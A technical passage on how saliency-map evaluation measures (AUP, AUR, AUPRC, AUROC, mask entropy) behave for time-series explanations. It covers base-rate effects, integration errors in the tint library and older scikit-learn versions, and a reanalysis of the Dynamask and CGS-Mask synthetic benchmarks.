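Mass accuracy, like weighted precision, requires scores of zero or more. In a colour image, each pixel has three channels with a score each, and Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine these into one non-negative score. They tried ten ways and reported the best for each method and measure, so someone who combines the channels differently may get lower numbers from the same method.

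### What trivial maps score

A score means little unless you know what a useless map and a perfect one would get. The table gives reference values for a map of 2,500 inputs, 125 of them relevant (a base rate of 5%). Values for the random maps are averages over many shuffles.

| Map | AUP, threshold | AUR, threshold | AUP, weighted | AUR, weighted | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input scores 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
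| Random order, scores spaced evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Random order, scores halving every 100 ranks | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Relevant inputs 1, all others 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half of the relevant inputs 1, all others 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Relevant inputs 1, irrelevant ones 0.9 except one at 0 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

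Threshold AUR has no fixed chance level, because a shuffled map's expected AUR is the mean of all its normalised scores. Two random maps have AURs of 0.50 and 0.06, so an AUR of 0.3 would be below chance for the first kind of map and five times chance for the second. The natural baseline is the expected AUR of the same map with its scores shuffled. For the ten-input map, this baseline is 0.28 and the actual AUR is 0.50.

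AUP is easier to interpret because its chance level is the base rate under both definitions, whatever the distribution of scores. But neither area is enough by itself, since the all-ones map has a perfect threshold AUR and a map that finds only half of the relevant inputs has a perfect AUP. AUPRC and AUROC give a perfect score to the map in the last row of the table, although nearly every input in it looks important.

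### How the base rate shifts the scores

If the ten-input map is enlarged a hundredfold, to 400 relevant and 600 irrelevant inputs, and each group keeps its mix of scores, all the measures keep their values. If the irrelevant inputs then become ten times as numerous, again with the same mix of scores, the saliency method separates the two groups as well as before, but the base rate falls from 40% to 6.25%.

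| Measure | Base rate 40% | Base rate 6.25% |
|---|---|---|
| AUP, threshold definition | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| AUR, threshold definition | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| AUPRC | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Normalised AUPRC | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Every measure that uses precision falls, while AUR and AUROC stay put.

The normalised AUPRC in the fifth row puts chance at 0 and a perfect ranking at 1:

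normalised AUPRC = (AUPRC − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula because the length of the planted signal varies. In some of its datasets, the signal covers 30 of 150 time steps in one class and 60 in the other, so chance is 0.2 in the first class and 0.4 in the second. The formula converts an AUPRC of 0.5 to 0.38 in the first class and 0.17 in the second. A negative value means that the map ranks the time steps worse than chance. For small maps, the exact chance value derived by Schoess and von Wangenheim should replace the base rate.

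Normalising fixes the two ends of the scale, but the score of a map between them can still change with the base rate, as it does in the table, from 0.65 to 0.54. AUP can be normalised in the same way, with the same limitation.

A more complete remedy is to recompute the score at a common base rate. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a study of methods for tracing generated images to the model that made them, does this for average precision. It gives the positives a total weight equal to the desired base rate, gives the negatives the remaining weight, and leaves every prediction score alone. It repeats the calculation for base rates from 1 in 4 down to 1 in 128, and average precision falls as positives become rarer. For saliency maps, the equivalent is to replace precision at each threshold with

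precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

where b is the chosen base rate, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. Both columns of the table would then give the same AUPRC and the same AUP. The choice of b is a convention, but so is the size of the background in a synthetic dataset.

### Should the size of the scores matter?

The main argument for ranking measures is that scores from different saliency methods have no common unit. A gradient is a slope, occlusion measures a change in the model's output, and a Dynamask score specifies how much of an input to keep. Min-max normalisation gives the scores the same range but not the same meaning. AUPRC and AUROC avoid the problem because they use only the order of the scores. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014), a study of gaze prediction, notes that researchers often count this as an advantage of AUROC.

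The same paper also warns that ignoring the sizes of the scores can produce counterintuitive results, if one accepts that a higher score should mean more. Bylinskii and colleagues give the example of a gaze map with high scores in the right places, which gets a high AUROC even if it has many weak false positives, because these lie far down the ranking. Normalised scanpath saliency penalises these false positives, which are also visible to someone looking at the map as a haze over the rest of the picture.

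Crabbé and van der Schaar want saliency maps to be parsimonious, selecting no more inputs than necessary, and legible, with each score clearly high or clearly low, because a map of a long series has many entries to read. They illustrate legibility with two groups of ten inputs. In the first, three inputs score 0.9 and seven score 0, which is easier to read than the second, where all ten score 0.5. Their proposed measure, mask entropy, captures this difference. Each input adds the most entropy when its score is 0.5 and none when its score is 0 or 1, so the total is 0.98 for the first group and 6.93 for the second.

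Their example is a good argument for looking at the sizes of scores, but not for using AUR. If the ten inputs in each group were the relevant ones, AUR would be 0.27 for the first group and 0.50 for the second, so the group that is harder to read would score higher. Since AUR is a mean, a few high scores and many moderate ones can give the same value. Entropy measures legibility more directly, and relevance mass accuracy measures how much of the saliency is in the right place. Either complements a ranking measure better than AUR does. Entropy also needs to be paired with a measure of correctness, because a map concentrated on the wrong inputs has low entropy too.

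### AUPRC or AUROC

Many researchers prefer AUPRC to other ranking measures because relevant inputs are usually rare. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in time series, calls AUPRC more informative than AUROC when anomalies are rare. Baer and colleagues likewise choose AUPRC because it suits sparse signals.

McDermott and colleagues object to treating this as a general rule. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most common citation, which appears 144 times, is to a paper arguing that the precision-recall curve can be more informative to look at, but not that the area under it is a better number for comparing models.

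McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on the use, not on how rare the positives are. Some defenders of AUPRC point out that AUROC looks misleadingly high when positives are rare, but McDermott and colleagues reply that comparing models depends on which improvements raise the score, not on its level. AUPRC differs from AUROC mainly in giving more weight to corrections near the top of the ranking. They therefore recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the top of the list matters, as in choosing molecules for laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when missing a positive is the worse error, or when nobody yet knows how the model will be used. Most benchmarks of saliency methods are run without knowing the eventual use, so by their argument AUROC should be the default. They don't object to reporting both.

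The reply about levels is convincing for comparing methods, but less so for a person who has one map and wants to know what fraction of the highlighted inputs are relevant. That fraction is the precision, which AUROC doesn't provide.

AUROC and AUPRC can support different conclusions about a detector even when the classes are balanced. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting when a reinforcement-learning agent meets unfamiliar conditions, uses AUROC as its main measure and AUPRC as a secondary one. In its balanced comparison, where chance is 0.5 for both, one detector has an AUROC of 0.495 and an AUPRC of 0.556. By AUROC, the detector is no better than chance, but its highest-scoring alarms are right somewhat more often than chance.

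Another objection to AUPRC is that it can favor groups with higher base rates when the data mix groups. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, and repeatedly corrected whichever single mistake most improved the chosen measure. Choosing corrections by AUPRC mostly benefited the 5% group, while choosing them by AUROC improved both groups about equally. In another version, they chose among random reorderings of the scores instead, and choosing by AUPRC made the ranking within the 1% group worse. They also prove that if the scores in the group with the lower base rate are accurate probabilities and that base rate is low enough, the correction that most improves AUPRC is almost always in the other group.

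The proof does not apply directly to saliency scores, because they are not probabilities. A similar bias could still arise when an experimenter pools the inputs of many series into one ranking. Series with long marked windows would then correspond to the group with more positives. Scoring each map separately and averaging the results prevents this bias between series, but not between the variables within a series.

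## How software computes the areas

The threshold definition makes AUP and AUR exact integrals, but published numbers come from code, which can return quite different values. One public implementation is in time_interpret (tint), a Python library that Enguehard (2023) introduced in *Time Interpret* as an extension of Captum for time series. Enguehard calls the library's measures for known relevant inputs "straightforward". The worked values below follow from the published code and are not results from any paper.

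### The code in tint

Apart from imports and some handling of data formats, the calculation in tint comes down to three lines:

```
precision, recall, thresholds = precision_recall_curve(mask, scores)
aup = auc(thresholds, precision[:-1])
aur = auc(thresholds, recall[:-1])
```

`precision_recall_curve` and `auc` both come from scikit-learn. According to *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking*, `precision_recall_curve` sorts the inputs by score, uses each distinct score as a threshold, and calculates ordinary, counted precision and recall at each one. It then adds a point with precision 1 and recall 0 so that a plotted curve reaches the axis. That point has no threshold, and the slice `[:-1]` removes it. `auc` uses the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the area underneath.

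`auc` raises an error when it gets fewer than two points. To avoid this, tint returns 0.0 for a map with a single threshold. A map that scores every input 1 therefore gets 0.0 for both areas, although its exact AUP is the base rate and its exact AUR is 1. This error matters little for a map that gives every input the same score, but with older versions of scikit-learn the same rule also gives perfect maps 0.0.

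The tint library's documentation page, *White Box Metrics*, calls AUP the "standard area under the precision curve" and cites no paper for it. The code counts inputs and varies a threshold, so it uses the threshold definition.

### Slopes where the curve has steps

Between two neighbouring scores the selection does not change, so precision and recall stay constant at their values for the higher score. The trapezoid rule uses the average of the values at both scores instead. For the ten-input map, the difference looks like this:

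| Threshold band | Width | Precision, exact | Precision, trapezoid | Recall, exact | Recall, trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
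| Area | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The trapezoid rule never makes AUR too low, because recall cannot rise as the threshold rises. The exact AUR is the mean normalised score of the relevant inputs, and the trapezoid rule in effect moves each of those scores halfway up to the next higher score in the map. The relevant scores 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 become 1.0, 0.8, 0.45 and 0.05, which raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.575. The error in AUR is therefore at most half the largest gap between neighbouring scores. In the idealised map of 2,500 inputs whose scores halve every 100 ranks, the largest gap is 0.007, so the error is negligible. The rule underestimates AUP where precision rises with the threshold, as it mostly does in a good map, and overestimates it where precision falls.

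For AUPRC, tint uses scikit-learn's `average_precision_score`, which adds up the areas of rectangular steps. Before version 0.19, that function used the trapezoid rule. The current documentation warns that the rule "can be too optimistic", but it can also underestimate the area. For the same four scores, the documented result was 0.79 in version 0.18, with the trapezoid rule, and is 0.83 now.

A version of AUP and AUR with steps is no longer than the one with slopes:

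```
widths = np.diff(thresholds, prepend=0)
aup = np.sum(widths * precision[:-1])
aur = np.sum(widths * recall[:-1])
```

If the scores are between 0 and 1 and the version of scikit-learn is recent, this gives the exact integrals, including 0.83 and 0.50 for the ten-input map. It also works for a map with a single threshold.

### Binary maps

The trapezoid error is largest for a map that contains only zeros and ones. Such a map has two thresholds. At 1, precision and recall have the values p and r that describe the selection. At 0, the selection includes everything, so precision is the base rate b and recall is 1. The exact areas are p and r, but the trapezoid rule gives

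AUP = (b + p) / 2

AUR = (1 + r) / 2

If 100 of 2,500 inputs are relevant, the relevant fraction b is 0.04, and a perfect binary map gets an AUP of 0.52. A binary map that selects only irrelevant inputs gets an AUR of 0.50, but it should get 0.

This error depends on exact ties. Suppose a map scores the 100 relevant inputs between 0.99 and 1, and spreads the other 2,400 evenly between 0 and 0.01. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.01 adds only one irrelevant input, so precision is nearly the same at both thresholds, and the trapezoid rule gives an AUP of 0.99. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 raises the exact AUP slightly, from 0.99 to 1.00, but lowers the value from tint's code to 0.52. A method that returns exact zeros and ones is therefore at a disadvantage on AUP, and usually at an advantage on AUR, when compared with a method that returns graded scores.

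### scikit-learn before version 1.1.1

In older versions of scikit-learn, such as 0.18, `precision_recall_curve` stopped once recall reached 1 and left out all lower thresholds. David R (2020) reported the effect in *precision_recall_curve giving incorrect results on very small example*, a post to the scikit-learn mailing list, using one negative item scored 0.25 and one positive item scored 0.75. A threshold of 0.25 selects both items and gives a precision of 0.5, but the output omitted this point.

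According to its release notes, scikit-learn fixed this in version 1.1.1, in May 2022, so the curve now includes the point where everything is selected. The documentation's example has four scores, 0.1, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.8, of which 0.35 and 0.8 belong to positives. The output shown for it had three thresholds in the old documentation and has all four in the newer one.

The missing thresholds did not affect average precision, which counts only the thresholds where recall rises. But AUP and AUR need the whole range of thresholds. If we min-max normalise the four scores from the documentation, the trapezoid code gives these results:

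| | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Trapezoid, scikit-learn 1.1.1 or later | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Trapezoid, earlier scikit-learn | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The old function dropped every threshold below the lowest-scoring relevant input, so it reduced the area most when a map scored all the relevant inputs highly. For the nearly perfect map described above, with all relevant inputs at 0.99 or more, it kept only the thresholds from 0.99 to 1, and the AUP fell from 0.99 to 0.01. It dropped no thresholds for the ten-input map, because one of that map's relevant inputs scores 0.

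A perfect binary map reaches full recall at a threshold of 1, so the old function returned only that threshold, and tint's rule for single thresholds set both areas to 0.0. Each cell of the next table gives AUP, then AUR, for a binary map with 100 relevant inputs out of 2,500.

| Inputs that score 1 | Exact | tint, newer scikit-learn | tint, older scikit-learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 relevant inputs | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.52, 1.00 | 0, 0 |
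| 99 of the relevant inputs | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.52, 0.995 | 0.52, 0.995 |
| 50 of the relevant inputs | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.75 |
| All 100 relevant inputs and 100 irrelevant ones | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.27, 1.00 | 0, 0 |
| 100 irrelevant inputs | 0, 0 | 0.02, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.50 |

With an older scikit-learn, a perfect map scores 0 on both AUP and AUR, while a map that misses one relevant input scores 0.52 on AUP and 0.995 on AUR. The same tint code gives different results with different scikit-learn versions, so anyone rerunning an old benchmark should check which version its environment installs.

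### What the original papers' code would settle

Crabbé and van der Schaar define the areas as exact integrals, so the integration rule depends on their code. Their paper appeared in June 2021, eleven months before the fix. If the code calls `precision_recall_curve`, their published values could include both the trapezoid error and the missing thresholds, but we can't tell from the paper's text whether they do. These errors would most affect the scores for their nearly binary Dynamask maps.

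For the weighted definition, the README in Ismail and colleagues' code repository names a script that runs the whole benchmark and a results folder for precision and recall, but does not describe the integration. Even with evenly spaced levels, the AUP depends on what value the code uses for precision at the 0% level, where it is undefined. Under the trapezoid rule, a perfect map gets an AUP of 0.95 if that value is 0, and 1 if it is copied from the 10% level.

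### The range of the scores

The code in tint takes its thresholds from the scores, so it integrates from the lowest score to the highest, whereas the definition uses the range from 0 to 1. The two ranges are the same after min-max normalisation, but tint lets users turn normalisation off. With normalisation off, dividing every score in the ten-input map by 100 gives an AUP of 0.008, and multiplying every score by 100 gives an AUP of 79.

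Switching normalisation off can give wrong areas if the lowest score is well above 0, even for a method like Dynamask, whose scores already lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the ten-input map is rescaled to the range from 0.5 to 1. The exact AUP is 0.61 and the exact AUR is 0.75, because every threshold below 0.5 selects all ten inputs. The code skips those thresholds and returns an AUP of 0.39 and an AUR of 0.29.

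The normalisation formula in Crabbé and van der Schaar's paper divides by the maximum, which has a similar effect. If a map's scores run from 0.2 to 1, the scaled scores run from 0 to 0.8, and code like tint's cannot return an area above 0.8. If some scores are negative, AUP can exceed 1.

### Signed scores

Many saliency methods give negative scores to inputs that lowered the model's output. Before computing AUP and AUR, the user has to decide whether to keep the signs or take absolute values. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, list this choice and the choice of normalisation among the settings that usually affect results significantly.

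Min-max normalisation raises zero scores when other scores are negative, so keeping the signs can give a fully correct map a poor result. Suppose 50 of the 100 relevant inputs raised the output and score 1, the other 50 lowered it and score −1, and the 2,400 irrelevant inputs score 0. After normalisation, the irrelevant inputs score 0.5, while the 50 relevant inputs that lowered the output score 0.

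| Treatment of signs | AUP, exact | AUR, exact | AUP, tint's code | AUR, tint's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Signed scores, min-max normalised | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

The code columns assume a recent version of scikit-learn and saliency maps that have already been scaled. Absolute values are the better default because a ground-truth mask marks which inputs matter, not whether they raise or lower the output. Signed scores make sense only if the mask marks evidence for one particular output.

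### One series or a whole batch

A benchmark usually evaluates hundreds of maps, and there are several ways to reduce the results to one number. tint computes a single curve for each tensor it receives. The example in its documentation is an array of 8 × 7 × 5 scores, which could hold eight series with seven time steps and five variables. tint ranks all 280 scores together and computes one AUP.

Pooling is risky when some maps have larger scores than others. Suppose a batch contains two series, one with the ten-input map and the other with the same map but every score divided by ten. If we normalise each map by itself, both get an exact AUP of 0.83, an AUR of 0.50 and an AUPRC of 0.79, and so does the batch, whether we pool the inputs or average the results. If we use one minimum and maximum for the whole batch and pool the inputs, AUP stays at 0.83, but AUR drops to 0.28 and AUPRC to 0.67.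 AUPRC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, but it still drops because the pooled ranking mixes series with different scales.

The tint documentation does not specify which formula the `normalize` option applies, or whether it applies the formula to each series separately. Users who want a particular scaling can scale the maps themselves, turn the option off, and call the function once per series.

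Pooling also changes how much each series counts. Pooled AUR is the mean score of all relevant inputs in the batch, so a series with 200 of them counts ten times as much as one with 20. Averaging over series gives them equal weight, but recall is 0/0 for a series with no relevant inputs, such as a control example without a planted signal. The current scikit-learn sets recall to 1 at every threshold in this case and issues a warning. After min-max normalisation, such a series gets an AUR of 1 and an AUP of 0, whatever its map looks like. It is better to leave these series out of the average and report how many there were.

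### Which measures toolkits offer

The tint library and *xaitimesynth*, Baer's package for generating series with planted signals, both score saliency maps against known relevant inputs, but they overlap only partly.

| Measure | tint | xaitimesynth |
|---|---|---|
| AUP and AUR | yes | no |
| AUPRC and AUROC | yes | yes |
| Mean absolute error and mean squared error | yes | yes |
| Mask entropy and mask information | yes | no |
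| Relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy | no | yes |
| Normalised scanpath saliency, adapted to model explanations | no | yes |
| Pointing game (is the highest-scoring input relevant?) | no | yes |

In a comparison of related packages, Baer lists only one other toolkit with measures of this kind, Quantus, and notes that it mainly targets images. Captum, which tint extends, has none. Baer gives no reason for leaving out AUP and AUR.

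Someone who uses *xaitimesynth* can add the two areas with the step-based code above. Mean absolute error, which both packages have, already contains AUR. For a map with scores between 0 and 1,

mean absolute error = b × (1 − AUR) + (1 − b) × mean score of the irrelevant inputs

In the ten-input map, the error is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.13 = 0.28. Unlike AUR, the error rises when irrelevant inputs score highly, so a map of all ones gets 0.60 here. When relevant inputs are rare, the error depends mostly on the irrelevant ones, so at a base rate of 4%, a map of all zeros has an error of only 0.04.

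## Tests on functions whose relevant inputs are written into the formula

The cleanest experimental test of a saliency method uses a hand-written function, because any error in the map must then come from the method or its settings. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) note in *TIMING*, a paper on a variant of Integrated Gradients, that a network trained on synthetic data doesn't provide this certainty, because it may not rely on the points that determined the labels.

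A formula also avoids a problem with methods that replace inputs with zeros. Jang and colleagues warn that such replacements can move a network's input into regions absent from its training data, where its gradients may be unreliable. A formula is not trained and gives the right output everywhere. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for saliency methods, is named after unit tests, the small checks with known answers that programmers run on parts of a program. Tests on hand-written functions serve much the same purpose.

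### The rare-feature and rare-time tests

Crabbé and van der Schaar ran two tests of this kind, on series with 50 variables and 50 time steps. An autoregressive process generates each variable, so every value is a weighted sum of the three before it plus random noise. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CGS-Mask*, who repeated the tests, give the formula as

xₜ = 0.25 xₜ₋₁ + 0.1 xₜ₋₂ + 0.05 xₜ₋₃ + εₜ

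where the noise ε comes from a standard normal distribution. The weights are small, so neighbouring values have a correlation of only about 0.3.

The function is the sum of squares introduced in the first section, calculated separately for each time step. In the rare-feature test, 5 variables are relevant during 25 time steps. In the rare-time test, 25 variables are relevant during 5 time steps. Both tests therefore have 125 relevant inputs out of 2,500, a base rate of 5%. Crabbé and van der Schaar repeated each test ten times.

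All the methods had an AUP between 0.99 and 1.00. Dynamask had an AUR of 0.58 in the rare-feature test and 0.68 in the rare-time test, while Integrated Gradients, occlusion, permutation and Shapley value sampling had AURs between 0.14 and 0.16. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that Dynamask identifies many more of the relevant inputs. If the scores are taken literally, it finds about four times as many.

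### Where the 0.14 comes from

The function is simple enough to work out what most of these methods should return. The following calculation is not in the paper. It assumes that the methods use a baseline of zero, and takes one relevant input with value x:

- Occlusion replaces x with 0, so the output falls by x².
- Shapley value sampling restores x at some point in a random order. This adds x² to the output, whichever inputs it has already restored.
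- Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from 0 to x. The slope at a fraction α of the way is 2αx, which averages x over the path, and multiplying by x gives x².

An irrelevant input never changes the output, so all three methods give it exactly 0. They return the same map, which ranks all 125 relevant inputs above all 2,375 irrelevant ones, so its AUPRC and AUROC are both 1. Dynamask cannot find more relevant inputs than this map does.

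The map's AUR is low because AUR is the mean normalised score of the relevant inputs, which here is the mean square divided by the largest square. Among 125 independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest square is typically about eight times the mean. The expected ratio is 0.13, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 between maps, so the published 0.14 is what a perfect ranking should get on this test. The variance of the process cancels out of the ratio, and integrating with the trapezoid rule adds only 0.004.

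The calculation also explains why permutation has a slightly higher AUR. Permutation replaces x with another value y of the same variable, which changes the output by x² − y². If the score is the absolute size of that change, the expected AUR is about 0.15, or 0.02 more than for the other three methods.

The table shows how many relevant inputs each threshold selects. The first map is a typical one of squares, in which the largest square is eight times the mean. The second is an idealised binary map that scores 73 relevant inputs 1 and everything else 0. Its AUR is 0.58.

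| Threshold | Relevant inputs selected, map of squares | Relevant inputs selected, binary map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 73 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 73 |
| 0.01 | 97 | 73 |
| Just above 0 | 125 | 73 |

The binary map selects more of the relevant inputs than the map of squares does at thresholds above 0.1, which make up 90% of the range. At a threshold of 0.01 the map of squares selects more, but thresholds that low hardly affect the average.

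Rescaling the squares alone closes the gap. Taking the square root of every score raises the expected AUR from 0.13 to 0.29. A second square root raises it to 0.49, and a third to 0.68, which matches Dynamask's AUR in the rare-time test. AUP stays at 1 because the irrelevant inputs remain at 0. The difference in AUR between Dynamask and the other methods therefore reflects how uniformly high the scores are, and is not evidence that Dynamask found inputs the others missed.

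### Does the baseline matter?

Crabbé and van der Schaar do not state which baseline they used for the other methods, but zero is the most likely choice. Jang and colleagues describe it as the typical baseline for time series. According to Captum's *Algorithms Comparison Matrix*, feature ablation usually uses zeros as well, and Captum's ablation code defaults to zero when the user gives no baseline. Enguehard's tint library includes the process and the function under the name Arma, and the quick-start example for Time Interpret uses a baseline of `inputs * 0` to explain that function.

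A different constant baseline would not change the argument much. Occlusion, Shapley value sampling and Integrated Gradients would all give an input a score of x² − b² instead of x², where b is its baseline value. The process has a mean of zero, so using each variable's average over the series as the baseline would make b² small compared with most values of x². A few relevant inputs close to zero would get slightly negative scores, but the large scores that determine AUR would barely change.

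The calculated values closely match the published ones, which is some evidence that the baseline was at or near zero. A baseline of 2, for example, would give most of the relevant inputs a negative score. After min-max normalisation, the irrelevant inputs would rank above these, and AUP could not be close to 1.

### What Dynamask's 0.58 means

Dynamask's maps are nearly binary, so its AUR is roughly the share of relevant inputs that it scores close to 1. An AUR of 0.58 corresponds to about 73 of the 125 relevant inputs, and 0.68 to 85. The other 40 to 52 get scores close to 0. Those scores may still be slightly higher than the scores of the irrelevant inputs, in which case Dynamask would rank the inputs as well as Integrated Gradients does.

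Leaving these inputs out can be reasonable. All 125 relevant inputs appear in the formula, but one with a value of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the output. In a normal sample, the 42% of values smallest in magnitude contribute only about 4% of the sum of squares. A map that leaves them out omits little of the output, yet its AUR is no higher than 0.58. Dynamask replaces inputs with values from neighbouring times instead of zeros, so the inputs it leaves out should mostly be ones whose replacement changes the output little, which are not necessarily the smallest.

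A map of squares describes these contributions more precisely, because each score, before normalisation, is exactly what that input added to the function's output. To get an AUR of 1, a map must give an input that added 0.01 the same score as one that added 8. AUR therefore penalises a map for showing how much each input contributed rather than only which inputs appear in the formula.

The number of inputs that a binary map selects also limits its AUR. If it selects a fraction a of all inputs and makes no mistakes, then

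AUR = a / base rate

When 5% of the inputs are relevant, an AUR of 0.58 requires selecting 2.9% of the inputs. A method that has to choose what fraction to select can raise its AUR by selecting more inputs, until no relevant ones are left.

### CGS-Mask on the same tests

Lu and colleagues use the threshold definition and the same two tests to evaluate their method, CGS-Mask. It searches for a binary map made of strips, each covering one variable for several consecutive time steps. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random maps, then combines, mutates and shifts their strips over 500 generations. It favours maps whose selected inputs change the output most when replaced with zeros.

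Every method had an AUP of at least 0.96. The table gives each method's AUR and mask entropy, which is lower when scores are closer to 0 or 1.

| Method | AUR, rare feature | AUR, rare time | Entropy, rare feature | Entropy, rare time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.14 | 0.13 | 11.1 | 48.3 |
| Permutation | 0.16 | 0.23 | 14.3 | 54.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.0 | 48.9 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.18 | 0.19 | 11.2 | 48.7 |
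| FIT | 0.27 | 0.39 | 13.8 | 51.6 |
| RISE | 0.35 | 0.33 | 14.4 | 47.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.42 | 12.6 | 41.5 |
| Dynamask | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| CGS-Mask | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |

FIT measures how each observation shifts the model's predicted distribution, RISE averages the model's output over many random masks, and DeepLIFT traces the difference between the output and a baseline output back to the inputs.

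CGS-Mask's scores are exactly 0 or 1, so its AUR, unlike that of a graded map, is ordinary recall, the share of relevant inputs that it selected. In the rare-feature test, it selected about 101 of the 125. This share depends heavily on the method's settings. For the rare-feature test, Lu and colleagues used 14 strips of 6 to 10 time steps, which cover 112 inputs if the average length is 8 and no strips overlap. For the rare-time test, they used 25 strips of 3 to 5 steps, or about 100 inputs. With almost no false positives, those totals would give AURs of about 0.90 and 0.80, not far from the published 0.81 and 0.82.

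These settings also match the known answer unusually closely. The rare-time test has 25 relevant variables and 5 relevant time steps, and CGS-Mask had 25 strips of at most 5 steps. Someone explaining a real model would not know these numbers in advance. However, Lu and colleagues report that adding strips in the rare-feature test did not significantly improve the value the algorithm maximises, as one would expect if the inputs still missing are close to zero. The smallest 19% of the relevant inputs contribute only about 0.4% of the sum of squares.

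The results for the graded methods are harder to explain. With a zero baseline, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley value sampling should return identical maps, but in the rare-time test their AURs are 0.13, 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLIFT should also return squares for this function, yet its AURs are 0.33 and 0.42. Lu and colleagues also count how often a score changes by more than 0.1 from one time step to the next. In the rare-feature test, a map that is zero outside the relevant inputs can have at most 130 such changes, 26 for each of the five variables, but they report 138 for Integrated Gradients and 142 for Shapley value sampling. The methods may have used different baselines or scaling in these runs, so the differences between the graded methods in this table deserve little weight.

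### Mask entropy and how easy a map is to read

A nearly binary map still has the advantage of legibility, which Crabbé and van der Schaar measure with mask entropy. For scores m between 0 and 1, it is

entropy = −Σ [m ln m + (1 − m) ln(1 − m)]

A score of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the entropy, and a score of 0.9 adds 0.33. Crabbé and van der Schaar sum over the relevant inputs, while Lu and colleagues sum over the whole map. The two sums are equal when every irrelevant input scores 0. Dynamask has by far the lowest entropy of the methods in the original tests. In the table above, its entropy is less than a tenth of occlusion's in the rare-feature test and about a seventh in the rare-time test.

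Entropies from the two tests are not comparable. Both tests have 125 relevant inputs with similar values, so a map of squares should have an entropy of about 33 in either. Lu and colleagues report 11 and 48 for occlusion, and the original results also differ by a factor of four to five between the tests. Neither paper explains the difference. The ratio of two methods' entropies within one test is safer to use than the entropies themselves.

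Crabbé and van der Schaar also report mask information, the sum of −ln(1 − m) over the relevant inputs. Higher values are better, according to tint's documentation. Like AUR, mask information increases with the scores on relevant inputs, but it rises much more steeply as they approach 1. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.22, while raising one from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, even though the second change is too small for a reader to notice. A score of exactly 1 makes the sum infinite, so the measure cannot be used to compare binary maps such as those from CGS-Mask.

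Lu and colleagues asked 254 participants, aged 5 to 83, to rank six unlabeled maps by how quickly they could tell the salient regions from the rest. CGS-Mask came first for 168 of them and had an average rank of 1.9, followed by Dynamask at 2.6 and occlusion at 3.3. CGS-Mask and Dynamask, the two maps people found easiest to read, also had the most nearly binary scores.

In a second task, participants had to find the most important of four variables over ten time steps. With a binary map, they took 6 seconds on average and 85% answered correctly, compared with 19 seconds and 41% with graded maps. However, the most important variable was simply the one whose scores had the largest sum, so participants could count ones in the binary map but had to add up decimals in the graded maps. The experiment shows that counting is easier than adding, which matters for someone reading a table of scores,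 but it doesn't show that people understood the model better.

Lu and colleagues also treat fewer jumps between neighbouring time steps as better, because smooth maps are easier to follow. On the rare-time test, a map can score better on this measure by leaving out relevant inputs. If the five relevant steps are consecutive and away from the ends of the series, a perfect binary map has two jumps for each of the 25 variables, or 50 in total. CGS-Mask has 35, so it scores better than the perfect map.

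Anyone can also make a graded map readable by applying a threshold afterwards, so readability does not require a method that produces binary maps itself. In the two tests, giving a score of 1 to every input with a non-zero square produces a perfect binary map, with an AUP and AUR of 1 and an entropy of 0. This is easy only because the irrelevant inputs score exactly 0. A trained network usually responds at least slightly to every input, so someone has to choose the threshold. Dynamask and CGS-Mask build this choice into the method, which is convenient, but AUR does not measure whether the choice is good.

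### Functions that would be harder to explain

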